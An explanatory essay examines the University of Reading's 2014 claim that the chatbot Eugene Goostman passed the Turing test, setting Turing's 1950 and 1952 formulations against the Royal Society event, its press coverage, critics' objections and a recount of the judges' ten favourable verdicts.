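# The 2014 Eugene Goostman Claim and What a Valid Turing Test Requires

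## What Turing proposed in 1950 and 1952

The Turing test checks whether a person questioning a machine in a typed conversation can reliably tell it from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, calling it the imitation game, to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot (a program that converses by text), had passed the Turing test. Thirty judges had each questioned it for five minutes, and ten of them failed to identify it as a machine. Many researchers rejected the claim, objecting to the pass mark, the short interviews, and the character the program's makers had given it, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Judging these objections requires knowing Turing's own rules, which differed each time he described the test.

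### A man, a woman and a judge

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with a parlour game for three people: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), whom most later writers call the judge. The judge, who may be of either sex, sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The judge asks them questions and they type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter link, so that their voices don't reveal which is the man and which is the woman.

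The man tries to make the judge misidentify the players. If the judge asks about the length of his hair, he might reply that it is shingled (a women's haircut) and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the judge, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that the judge should ignore the other player, but this doesn't help, since the man can type the same thing. At the end the judge decides either that X is the man and Y is the woman, or the reverse.

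Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as when a man and a woman play. The standard is therefore a comparison between two sets of games. Suppose men fool the judge in 35 games out of 100. A machine would have to fool the judge in at least 35 out of 100 to do as well. Turing gave no percentage here. The man's results are a sensible benchmark because he, like the machine, is pretending to be something he is not.

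The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's paper in a 2004 collection, argued that the man-imitates-woman game is part of the test's scoring, though some readers have treated the man and woman as scene-setting. The wording of Turing's question supports Copeland. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2026), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues followed his reading and ran both games, one to test a machine and the other to measure how often a man succeeds.

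It is less clear whom the machine should imitate. If it takes the man's part, its opponent is still a woman, and it may have to pass as one. But eight pages later Turing restated the question with "the part of B being taken by a man". Copeland thought it unlikely, on balance, that Turing wanted the machine to impersonate a woman in particular, and nearly all later experimenters have asked machines only to pass as human.

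Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counted four line-ups in the 1950 paper: man against woman, machine against woman, machine against machine, and machine against man. He took these changes as a sign that Turing was conducting a thought experiment, and that people who stage the test have misread him. The first conclusion is persuasive. Turing imagined a reader asking why nobody should try the experiment at once, with a number of interrogators and some statistics, and replied that he was asking whether any imaginable computers would do well. But he also wrote, in a passage Gonçalves quotes, that the only really satisfactory support for his beliefs would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". He therefore expected somebody to run it eventually, though he never wrote out a protocol.

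Turing treated success in the game as a criterion for thinking, not a definition of it. Failure would carry less weight than success. He granted the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose because its thinking was so unlike a person's. A man trying to pass as a machine would also lose as soon as someone gave him arithmetic to do. Turing called the objection "a very strong one" but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did learn to play well.

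### The questions he had in mind

Turing illustrated the game with three short exchanges. The judge asks for a sonnet on Scotland's Forth Bridge, and the player declines, saying it never could write poetry. The judge then asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the player answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Finally, the judge sets a chess problem with a lone king against a king and rook, and the player announces mate after 15 seconds.

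Turing did not comment on the wrong sum, but later in the paper he explained why a machine might make such a mistake. Critics said a judge could unmask a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic. Turing answered that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose.

Within a few lines, the judge has moved from verse to arithmetic to chess. Turing liked the question-and-answer method because it could bring in almost any field of human endeavour. He ruled out only practical demonstrations. Players may brag about their charms, strength or heroism as much as they please, but the judge cannot ask them to prove it.

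Turing gives a longer sample dialogue in his reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing compared the game, without the human player, to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". His examiner asks about the opening of the candidate's sonnet, which compares someone to a summer's day, and whether a spring day would do as well. The candidate says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then gets the candidate to agree that Dickens's Mr Pickwick reminds one of Christmas, and points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The candidate answers that the phrase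 means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

Each question here after the first tests the previous answer. A program with prepared remarks about poetry might answer the first question convincingly, but it would need a lot of luck to do the same with the fourth. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine "an easy contrivance" if its answers were as "satisfactory and sustained" as these.

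### The forecast

Turing described the game in section 1 of the paper, on pages 433 and 434 of the journal *Mind*. The figures behind the 2014 announcement appear on page 442, at the start of section 6, where he stated his own beliefs before answering nine objections because he thought this would help the reader.

Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time" a suitably programmed computer would be good enough at the game to fool an average judge fairly often. After questioning the players for five minutes, the judge would have at most a 70% chance of "making the right identification". He specified a storage capacity of about 10⁹, which by his definition means binary digits. That is roughly 125 megabytes, about 6,000 times the capacity he gave for the Manchester computer.

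The 70% is the judge's success rate, not the machine's. Turing expected the judge to be right in at most seven games out of ten, and therefore wrong in at least three. A machine that only just fulfilled the forecast would still lose most of its games, whereas a judge who tossed a coin would be wrong in five out of ten on average.

He then added a second belief, that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Both beliefs are worded as predictions, and researchers disagree over whether the first also sets a pass mark fixed in advance. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), for example, say in *Who are you?* that it does not.

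### The 1952 broadcast

Turing returned to the test in a BBC radio discussion called "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?". The catalogue entry for the surviving typescript (Turing Archive, *AMT/B/6*) gives the broadcast dates as 14 and 23 January 1952. The other speakers were Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite.

In Turing's 1952 version, a jury replaced the single judge and questioned one hidden participant at a time. The machine sat in a distant room and sent back typewritten answers, trying to pass as a man. It would pass the test only if it fooled "a considerable proportion" of the jurors, who "should not be expert about machines". Turing did not say how large that proportion had to be.

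He also wanted each jury to judge "quite a number of times" and sometimes to be dealing with a real man. Otherwise, he explained, jurors could say it was a machine every time without proper thought. The 1950 game doesn't need this precaution because the judge compares two players side by side and knows that one of them is human.

Turing was as liberal about the questions as before. When Braithwaite asked whether they would have to be sums, or whether he could ask the machine what it had had for breakfast, Turing replied, "Oh yes, anything." A juror could also make statements, as a barrister might, such as telling the machine that it was only pretending to be a man. The machine could use all sorts of tricks to seem more human, such as waiting before it answered or making spelling mistakes.

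Newman then remarked that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing agreed: "at least 100 years, I should say." This is hard to reconcile with the fifty years in the 1950 paper, unless he was now thinking of a much fuller success than fooling the average judge three times in ten, and the broadcast does not make clear whether he was. It is at least a reason to be careful about treating the three-in-ten figure as his final view of what a machine had to achieve.

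### Two formats and two rates

Later experimenters have used both of Turing's arrangements, and the results mean different things. In a *three-party test*, such as the 1950 game, one judge questions a machine and a hidden human in the same session and says which is which. In a *two-party test*, one judge questions a single hidden partner and says whether it is human or machine. The 1952 version is a two-party test with a jury. The *hidden human*, also called the foil, confederate or witness, is the unseen person with whom the judge compares the machine.

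In a three-party test, the judge compares the machine with a real person who has had the same chance to convince, so every vote for the machine is also a vote against that person. In a two-party test, the judge has nobody to compare the partner with and can be as suspicious or as trusting as they like. A judge who calls every partner a machine will identify every machine correctly but will be wrong about every human. A two-party result for a machine is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the same judges rated the hidden humans. Temtsin and colleagues add that the three-party game is the only format for which Turing gave an explicit benchmark.

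Two rates recur in the experiments. The *misidentification rate* is the share of games in which the judge fails to make the right identification. Turing forecast a misidentification rate of at least 30%. The *win rate* is the share of three-party games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Random guessing would give a win rate of 50%, and a rate reliably above that means judges find the machine more convincing than the people it plays against. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported a win rate of 73% for GPT-4.5, a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce language), when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike character.

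When the judge must choose between Turing's two verdicts, the misidentification rate and the win rate are equal, because the only possible mistake is to pick the machine as the human. The rates can differ once the score sheet offers more choices. Warwick and Shah (2016), in *The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities*, described the 2014 tests, which they had run themselves, and in which judges could mark each partner as human, machine or unsure. A judge who is unsure about both partners has not made the right identification, but has not picked the machine as the human either, so the game raises the misidentification rate but not the win rate.

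Warwick and Shah noted that "right identification" can then mean either that the judge labels both partners correctly or only that the judge identifies the machine, even if the judge also takes the human for a machine. Under the 1950 rules, a judge cannot label both partners as machines.

### What Turing left open

Turing left open many decisions that anyone running the test has to make. He never said how many games or judges a sound result requires. He came closest in 1950, when an imagined reader suggests using a "number of interrogators", and in 1952, when he has the jury judge "quite a number of times".

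Turing said only that the judges should be average and not experts on machines. That presumably excludes computer scientists, but he did not say whether organisers should brief the judges on how such programs work or let them practise first. He said even less about the hidden humans. In 1950 he wrote that the hidden player's job is to help the judge, and he gave some advice on how to do it. He did not discuss that player's age, education or command of the language, though all of these affect how human a typed answer looks. In 1952 he did not say what the hidden men should try to do.

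Turing mentions five minutes of questioning only in his forecast, not in the rules of the game, so how long he meant an interview to last is debatable.

Turing also attached no stakes to the game. The players in his 1950 version have aims, but nothing happens to them if they fail. A bored hidden human who types one-word answers makes the machine's task much easier, so experimenters have had to devise their own incentives. Wellyanto and colleagues ran a variant in which the impersonator mimics a particular person known to the judge, and offered their all-human groups $10 a round. The judge and the genuine player each received $5 if the verdict was correct, and the impersonator received the full $10 if it was wrong.

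## What happened at the Royal Society in June 2014

Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah ran their tests on Friday 6 and Saturday 7 June 2014 at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, in London. Saturday was the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. Warwick was a visiting professor at the University of Reading and a deputy vice-chancellor of Coventry University. Reading's School of Systems Engineering organised the event with RoboLaw, an EU-funded project on regulating new robotic technologies. Members of the public could watch.

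*Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) gives the fullest account of the event. Warwick and Shah chose the three-party test because their earlier experiments had shown it to be harder for machines than the two-party test. Five chatbots took part at their invitation: Eugene Goostman, Elbot, JFred, Ultra Hal and Cleverbot. A team led by Vladimir Veselov, a Russian-born programmer living in the United States, developed Goostman. Another developer, Eugene Demchenko, came from Ukraine and lived in Russia.

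### The schedule

The organisers divided the two days into six sessions, each with five judges, five hidden humans and all five programs. Each session had five rounds. In every round the five judges played at the same time, each with a different program and a different hidden human. The judges changed partners between rounds, so by the end of a session each had met every program and every hidden human in that session once.

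Each judge and each hidden human served in only one session, so the event used 30 of each. A session had five rounds of five games, or 25 games, which made 150 in all. Each game contained two conversations, so the organisers could speak of 300 conversations. Goostman played 30 games, one with each judge, so its score is a share of both judges and games.

The judges had answered a call for volunteers. According to Warwick and Shah's 2016 paper, the judges included a Fellow of the Royal Society, a professor of artificial intelligence, a member of the House of Lords and two actors. One of the actors was Robert Llewellyn, who played the robot Kryten in the television comedy *Red Dwarf*. The peer was Lord Sharkey, who had led the campaign for Turing's posthumous pardon.

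### One judge's session

The five judges sat at terminals in one room, and the hidden humans sat in another that visitors could not enter. Each judge's screen had two message boxes side by side, one for each partner, and the program might be on the left or the right. Judges could write to either partner at any time and divide the five minutes however they liked. Nobody could change or withdraw a message after sending it. After five minutes, the system ended both conversations and did not transmit unfinished sentences.

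Each hidden human had only one box on their screen and saw the judge's messages to them but never the program's answers, so they couldn't make their own replies look different from the program's. Large screens showed the conversations live to visitors.

Time stamps in the transcripts indicate the pace. In one of Goostman's games on the Friday afternoon, the judge asked the partner on the left for their worst memory at 16:20:48. Twelve seconds later the judge asked the partner on the right about breakfast, a question Braithwaite had suggested to Turing on the radio in 1952. The judge switched between them until 16:25:37, sending five messages to the left and six to the right. The next round began about three minutes later. Where the published transcripts include consecutive rounds, these started seven to nine minutes apart, so a judge had a few minutes to fill in each score sheet and finished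 judging in roughly 40 minutes.

The Dutch science writer Bennie Mols was one of the 30 judges and described one of his chats in Communications of the ACM. After a greeting, he asked what his partner thought of the Turing test and the situation in Ukraine, and whether the glass was half full. The partner dodged the Ukraine question by promising an answer tomorrow. Soon afterwards it sent a long reply, faster than a person could type, that mentioned its "makers". By then, Mols was sure he was talking to a chatbot, and he thought the whole thing was a "piece of cake". Time ran out just after he asked for a favourite memory.

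### What the participants knew and what the judges recorded

The organisers told the judges that each pair consisted of one human and one machine, and asked them to confirm by email that they understood. They gave no details of the people or programs, but warned the judges that the hidden humans might include children and people whose first language was not English. The warning was reasonable, since the judges were free to raise any topic "within the boundaries of courtesy" and might have been talking to a child. But it also meant the judges knew that a hidden human could be someone like the character Goostman was playing.

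The organisers gave the hidden humans very little guidance beyond asking them to be themselves and not to give away their identity or personal information. They offered them no payment or other incentive.

After each game the judge filled in a score sheet, marking each partner as human, machine or unsure. A judge who chose "machine" was asked to mark how humanlike the conversation had been out of 100, with 100 meaning just like a human's. A judge who chose "human" was asked whether the person was male or female, a native or non-native speaker of English, and a child, a teenager or an adult.

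Some judges recorded verdicts that contradicted what the organisers had told them, such as that both conversation partners were human or both were machines. One judge identified Goostman as a machine and then gave it 100 out of 100 for humanlike conversation.

The organisers' two papers give conflicting accounts of what happened between the end of a conversation and the verdict. Warwick and Shah wrote in their 2015 paper that the judge "could see the entire two parallel transcripts" before deciding, but in their 2016 paper they wrote that the screen "would cut off", so judges had to rely on instinct and first impressions. Both papers cover the same 150 games and share three of Goostman's transcripts, but neither mentions the discrepancy.

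Mols's account fits the later version better, because he remembered the screen going blank when time ran out. But that is one judge's recollection, and the transcripts could have reappeared afterwards. Whether judges could reread them matters because a judge typing to two partners at once can easily miss that one of them has ignored a question, and rereading would give the judge a chance to notice.

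The university named John Barnden, a professor at the University of Birmingham and a former head of the British AI society, as independent adjudicator for the scoring. It said his job was to ensure that the results were accurate. There is no reason to doubt the count, and the dispute that followed was about what the count meant.

### The result

Twenty of the 30 judges identified Goostman as a machine. The other ten either took it for a human or marked it "unsure". These counts follow from the percentages Warwick and Shah gave for each program, since every program played 30 games.

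| Program | Judges who did not identify it as a machine (of 30) | Misidentification rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman | 10 | 33% |
| Elbot | 8 | 27% |
| JFred | 6 | 20% |
| Ultra Hal | 4 | 13% |
| Cleverbot | 2 | 7% |

Goostman fooled two more judges than Elbot did. Across the five programs, the judges failed to spot the machine in 30 of 150 games, or 20%.

### Goostman's earlier contests

Goostman's makers dated its creation to 2001, and by 2014 it had competed several times for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots. It had been runner-up three times by 2008, according to Shah, but finished eighth in 2011.

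Warwick and Shah had tested Eugene Goostman twice before. After the Royal Society event, the organisers presented its results as a steady improvement, from 25% of judges fooled at Reading in 2008 to 29.17% at Bletchley Park in 2012 and 33% in 2014.

The 2008 figure is doubtful. Reading hosted the Loebner Prize that year, and *Winner of 2008 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence* (Shah, 2009) reported that Elbot won by deceiving three judges. Goostman came second, having convinced one, a journalist from *The Times*. *The Independent* reported that 12 judges had assessed Elbot, which puts its score at 25%. If Goostman also faced 12 judges, its score was about 8%.

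One possible explanation is that the 25% was Elbot's score. In their 2015 paper, Warwick and Shah described a steady improvement in "the best machine's performance" from 2008 to 2014, and Goostman was not the best machine in 2008. But the later figure may also rest on a different count. *The 2008 Reading University Turing Tests* (Warwick and Shah, 2016) explains that the organisers secretly included some pairs of two humans and some of two machines to make sure the judges were paying attention, and Goostman played in the machine pairs too.

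The 2012 figure is better supported. The organisers held that contest at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre where Turing had worked, to mark the centenary of his birth. Popular Science's *Simulated 13-Year-Old Boy “Eugene Goostman” Wins Largest-Ever Turing Test* (2012) reported 30 judges, 25 hidden humans and five programs, with Goostman winning on 29%. The more exact 29.17% cannot be a share of 30 judges, since that would be 8.75 judges. Seven out of 24 gives that percentage, so the organisers presumably counted only some of the games.

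Whatever the right figure for 2008 is, the 2014 result was slightly higher than the 2012 one. It made news because it crossed 30%.

### The announcement

Warwick announced the result at the Royal Society at the end of the Saturday. The University of Reading's press release the next day, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), described it as a "historic milestone in artificial intelligence set by Alan Turing". The release presented the pass rule as if it were Turing's own, saying that a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time in a series of five-minute typed conversations. The university also said that Goostman had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. This slightly overstated the result, since a judge who ticks "unsure" has not been convinced.

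Warwick expected people to object that other programs had already passed. He answered in the release that this event involved more simultaneous comparison tests than any before it, was independently verified, and placed no restrictions on the conversations. He said that a true Turing test does not set the topics in advance, and that he was therefore "proud to declare that Alan Turing's Test was passed for the first time". He also called a computer that could trick people in this way a "wake-up call to cybercrime".

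Veselov said the main idea was that the character could claim to know anything, while the character's age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". For 2014 the team had improved what he called the "dialog controller", which was meant to make the program converse more naturally than one that only answers questions.

The first version of the release mistakenly called Eugene Goostman a supercomputer, which is a machine of exceptional processing power. Goostman was a chatbot, and anyone could try a version of it in a web browser. The copy that Phys.org published on 9 June, *First Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), names the winner as the "supercomputer Eugene Goostman", one of "five supercomputers" in the contest. The university later changed both phrases to refer to a computer programme and added a note at the bottom of the page to say so.

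The university's archived page also gives the number of judges and lists details about the tests. The Phys.org copy has neither, so its readers learned that Goostman had convinced 33% of the judges but not how many there were.

### The first headlines

Most of the early coverage repeated the announcement. The Press Association, a British news agency, reported that a "super computer" had duped humans into thinking it was a 13-year-old boy. Vice's *Sorry, Internet, a Computer Didn’t Actually ‘Pass’ the Turing Test* quoted that line and noted that the *Daily Mail* went further and told readers the computer could "think".

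Mike Masnick collected headlines about the claim for Techdirt's *No, A 'Supercomputer' Did NOT Pass The Turing Test*. The *Guardian*, CNET, ZDNet and Gizmodo all reported as fact that Eugene Goostman had passed. *Computerworld* and Ars Technica also repeated the word "supercomputer".

Some outlets soon began to qualify their reports. Paul Raeburn followed the coverage for Knight Science Journalism, which reviews science reporting. The Verge first reported that a computer had passed the Turing test. Late on the morning of 9 June, it changed this to "allegedly passes" and added a note about a controversy without explaining it. Raeburn did not consider inserting one word an update. He suspected that many reporters secretly wanted a machine to pass because it made a much better story.

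### The objections

Objections had begun by 9 June, and within days computer scientists, cognitive scientists and philosophers were raising them. Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, was among the first. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* records his argument that Turing had never set 30% as a pass mark, that five minutes was too short, and that the designers had bent the rules by making their character a 13-year-old Ukrainian. He added that Goostman wasn't the first to pass by the organisers' criteria. In 1972 a chatbot called PARRY, which imitated a person with schizophrenia, had fooled 48% of the psychiatrists who judged it.

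In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also rejected the pass mark. But he relied more on Turing's sample dialogue about Mr Pickwick and Christmas, which he thought required conversation far beyond any existing chatbot. To illustrate this, he asked an online version of Goostman whether a shoebox was bigger than Mount Everest, and did not get an answer.

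Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, wrote in *The New Yorker* that the victory mainly showed how easy it is to fool people. Bianca Bosker consulted him and other critics for HuffPost's *Don't Believe The So-Called Turing Test Breakthrough*. Hugh Loebner, the founder of the Loebner Prize, told her that the interviews had been far too short. He and the psychologist Robert Epstein agreed that Turing had mentioned five minutes as part of a prediction, not as a condition for passing. The artificial intelligence researcher Douglas Lenat compared chatbots to a parrot that has learnt to say things on cue, which may be adorable but isn't intelligent.

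Two more detailed objections appeared on 10 June. In *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, published by HuffPost, Copeland argued that Warwick and Shah had confused Turing's forecast for the year 2000 with his criterion for passing the test. Copeland readily accepted that the forecast had come true, a few years late.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2014), in *Turing Testing and the Game of Life*, objected to the idea of passing by percentage. He wrote in the University of Southampton's *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* that a real pass would need a system with "lifelong verbal capacity, indistinguishable from a real pen-pal". This standard is much stricter than Copeland's, and stricter than anything Turing wrote down.

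Others followed with variations on the same themes:

- David Auerbach, in Slate (2014), objected that the program understood nothing of the conversation and used prepared text to fill up the time.
- The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in NeuroBanter's *The importance of being Eugene*, called the announcement "a major overstatement" and thought the character was a way of gaming the test.
- The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2014), in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, found that the program lost track of the conversation, and argued that playing a child with limited English restricted a supposedly unrestricted test.
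- The philosopher Alva Noë (2014), in *The Turing Test Is Not What You Think It Is*, blamed the game itself, which he thought made it too easy for "a mindless bag of tricks" to imitate thinking.

Kurzweil had something to gain from a pass. He had publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 going to a charity of the winner's choice. When people wrote to congratulate him on winning, he told them the congratulations were premature.

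Warwick defended the result to HuffPost. He said, correctly, that Turing had never required the machine to play an adult or a native speaker, and he likened Goostman's success to Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov. Few people seem to have shared that view. Mols, who had been in the room, reported that there was no big party at the Royal Society, and thought most people knew the result was nothing like Deep Blue's. Even Veselov was modest about it. Aaronson quoted him on 10 June as saying that the contest's conditions had made it simpler, and that there was "no scientific breakthrough, but lots of media noise".

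In June 2014 none of these critics could read the conversations on which the claim rested, because the organisers were keeping the transcripts for academic papers. Aaronson and Kurzweil had tried versions of the program that were available online, and Aaronson acknowledged that his might not be the latest, so their chats are weaker evidence of how Goostman performed at the Royal Society than the transcripts would have been. The press release was enough to establish the objections to the pass mark, the time limit and the character, even without the transcripts.

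Warwick and Shah published the ten conversations in question in 2015, and still maintained that Goostman had passed. They left out the transcripts of the 20 games in which judges identified it as a machine, though they described a few of the verdicts. They also wrote that Goostman often did worse when the judge dominated the conversation throughout.

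## The pass mark and what ten verdicts out of thirty can show

The 2014 claim rests only on the fact that ten judges out of 30, or 33%, is above the 30% pass mark. This is a pass only if 30% is the right mark and 30 games are enough to show that a program has reached it.

### The case for 30%

The longest defence of the mark is in Warwick and Shah's *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015). They conceded that Turing's sentence about a 70% chance of making the right identification reads more like a prediction than a rule. But they argued that Turing never listed rules and that this is the only place where he "directly stated parameters" for his game, so anyone who wants to run his test, rather than one they prefer, has to use his numbers. They took the number of judges from the 1952 broadcast, reasoning that a jury means at least twelve people, each questioning the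 machine in their own way, and that hundreds are unnecessary.

They also saw nothing wrong with a low mark, because they denied that the test measures human-level intelligence. In their view, a pass shows only that a machine can converse well enough to fool some people for a short time. They suspected critics such as Shanahan of concluding that Goostman could not have passed because it was obviously not intelligent. Perhaps some did, but the objection to the low mark doesn't depend on that reasoning.

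Many others have read Turing the same way. Mols, the science writer who served as a judge, took 30% to be Turing's criterion when he described the event in Communications of the ACM. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) notes that many people treat five minutes and 30% as the rules, and argues that neither is stringent enough.

The organisers stated the pass mark inconsistently. In the paper that published the ten conversations, Warwick and Shah required the judges to be wrong "more than 30% of the time", as the university's press release had. In the later defence they required "30% or more", which is closer to Turing's "not more than 70 per cent". With 30 judges, the difference is one vote, because nine wrong verdicts, exactly 30%, would have matched Turing's forecast but missed the mark the university announced.

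### A forecast about an easier task

Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who had written a book about the test, replied within days of the announcement. He argued that a machine passes the test when judges do no better than chance at identifying it. Turing's forecast was that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time after a short conversation. Shieber concluded that Turing was predicting success at something much simpler than the test itself. Goostman's judges were right in 20 games out of 30, or 67%, which is about what Turing forecast and well above chance.

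Shieber added that if the forecast were the standard, one could argue that ELIZA had met it some 35 years early. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot of the 1960s, matches patterns in what the user types and returns the user's own words as questions.

Copeland argued in HuffPost that Turing could not have thought fooling 30% of judges was passing, because he expected a program to do that by about 2000 but said in 1952 that it would take until at least 2050 for one to pass. This assumes that Turing had the same game in mind both times and had not simply become more cautious by 1952. Harnad, writing for the University of Southampton, called the forecast a "throwaway remark", although he allowed that success could only come by degrees.

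The wording of the 1950 paper gives a better reason to side with the critics. Warwick and Shah overlooked the comparison with the man-imitates-woman game, which Turing made eight pages before the forecast. He offered that comparison as his replacement question, though it sets no pass rate. The 30% comes from a sentence that begins "I believe". Someone who predicted in 1950 that chess programs would win three games in ten against an average player by 2000 would not have meant that this made them the player's equal.

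If the 30% was a forecast, Goostman may still have fulfilled it. Copeland thought so, and so did Noë, who found the angry reaction odd. He compared it to feeling that a football team that wins on penalties did not deserve to win. But both took the figure of ten in 30 at face value.

### What Shah said in 2016

Two years after the announcement, one of the organisers seems to have given a different answer. Cambridge University Press ran a Q&A to promote Warwick and Shah's book *Turing's Imitation Game*. The answers refer to "our experiments" and are most likely Shah's, since she also wrote a signed article for the publisher's blog that October. One answer, evidently to a question about whether a machine had passed the test, begins, "No, not in the sense that Turing would have envisaged."

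The full answer is more guarded than this line, which looks like a retraction when quoted alone. It says that the 2014 experiment "could be said" to have overcome a first challenge, wrong identification by 30% of a panel of judges, but that even this depends on how one interprets a single statement of Turing's while ignoring what he said before and after it. Another answer says the test is meant to find out whether a machine can answer any question satisfactorily and in a sustained way, which no existing machine could do.

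So if the words are hers, Shah was treating 30% as an early stage. Warwick and Shah took a similar view in their 2016 paper, which called their five-minute test "the beginning, not the end of the line". That position is reasonable, but in 2014 the university announced a pass rather than a first stage, and that announcement was wrong if no machine has passed in the sense Turing envisaged.

*The Turing test is more than mere theatre* (Shah, 2016) mentions two earlier scores well above 30%. A program achieved a 50% deception rate at the first Loebner Prize in 1991, which restricted the questions. Rollo Carpenter, the developer of Cleverbot, claimed that people at a 2011 event in Guwahati, India, had rated it 59.3% human, based on 1,334 votes. At the Royal Society three years later, only two of 30 judges, or 7%, failed to identify Cleverbot as a machine. The versions and voting methods may have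 differed, but with a gap this large, a percentage means little unless we know how the organisers obtained it.

### Three possible marks

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes three ways of scoring the game. Some accounts use the figures in Turing's forecast. Others require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the judge that it is the human. Still others compare the judges' accuracy with their accuracy in the man-imitates-woman game.

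If a machine fools only 30% of judges, they can still tell it from a person most of the time. That rate is a sensible forecast of progress, but it is too low to call the machine indistinguishable from a person.

In a three-party test where the judge has to choose, the natural pass mark is 50%, because that is the rate guessing would produce. If judges can also answer "unsure", as they could in 2014, guessing no longer produces 50%, so 50% is no longer the obvious pass mark.

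In a two-party test, 50% is harder to interpret, because judges don't always recognise real people either. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, recruited 500 participants and assigned some of them to question a single hidden partner for five minutes. These judges identified GPT-4, a large language model, as human in 54% of games and real people as human in 67%. GPT-4's rate was close to the 50% expected from guessing and significantly below the rate for people. Jones and Bergen counted this as a pass because they had set the mark at 50%. GPT-4 would have failed if they had required it to do as well as people.

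The same two researchers reported an earlier online experiment in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). The paper argues that the stricter requirement, matching the human rate, may be too much to expect, because the machine has to deceive the judge while the hidden human only has to be honest.

Turing's comparison with the man-imitates-woman game avoids this unfairness, since the man is deceiving the judge too. The pass mark is then the rate at which the men fool the judges, which nobody can know without running the games. Goostman's 33% would look like a comfortable pass if the men fooled the judges 20% of the time, but a failure if they fooled them 45% of the time. Warwick and Shah ran no such games in 2014, so their result can't be compared with this mark.

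This mark compares two different tasks, hiding one's sex and hiding that one is a machine, and success at one may not be a fair measure of success at the other. The 2023 experiment's report also pointed out that if the man and the machine both pretend to be women, the judge may not realise that a machine could be playing, and so may ask gentler questions. Still, it is the only one of the three marks that Turing put forward as his question. The 50% mark comes from later writers, though it fits the idea of indistinguishability well.

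### The ten verdicts

The University of Reading said that Goostman had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. Warwick and Shah went through the verdicts one by one in the second half of their paper on the ten conversations, and those verdicts do not support the claim.

| Verdict on Goostman | Hidden human marked "human" | Hidden human marked "unsure" | Hidden human marked "machine" | Total |
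|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Human" | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| "Unsure" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Six of the ten judges marked Goostman as human, which is 20% of the 30. The other four were unsure. One of the four gave it 100 out of 100 for humanlike conversation, and another gave the hidden human, a woman, 20 out of 100 and marked her as a machine.

Only two judges made the mistake Turing described in 1950, taking the machine for the human and the human for the machine. Four others marked both partners as human.

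Warwick and Shah included the unsure judges because, read literally, they had not made "the right identification". The organisers could also have claimed a higher score. Three more judges identified Goostman correctly but got the hidden human wrong or were unsure about them, so 13 judges failed to label both partners correctly. Warwick and Shah chose the lower count, which they considered stricter. The same 30 games can yield at least five different results:

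| What counts against the judge | Judges (of 30) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Marking Goostman "human" and the hidden human "machine" | 2 | 7% |
| Marking Goostman "human" | 6 | 20% |
| Marking Goostman "human", with each "unsure" counted as half | 8 | 27% |
| Marking Goostman "human" or "unsure" (the organisers' count) | 10 | 33% |
| Any mistake or "unsure" about either partner | 13 | 43% |

Turing's game would have required the judges to choose which partner was human, and some of their choices can be inferred from the score sheets. Two of the unsure judges had recognised the hidden human, so they would have identified Goostman as the machine. The judge who gave the woman 20 out of 100 had ruled her out, so that judge would have chosen Goostman as the human. Adding the two judges who had the pair the wrong way round gives Goostman three clear wins. Seven judges had given both partners the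 same label, and nobody can tell which they would have chosen. Under Turing's rules, Goostman would therefore have won between three and ten of the 30 games, and it would have exceeded 30% only if all seven had chosen it as the human.

Warwick and Shah themselves pointed out that counting "unsure" in the machine's favour also lets a machine pass by saying nothing. In one of the 2014 games, Cleverbot sent a judge only blank replies, apparently because of a technical fault. The judge tried "silence is golden" and "you make great conversation", then gave a verdict of "unsure". Under the organisers' rule that verdict counted in Cleverbot's favour, so one of its two successes was presumably due to the fault.

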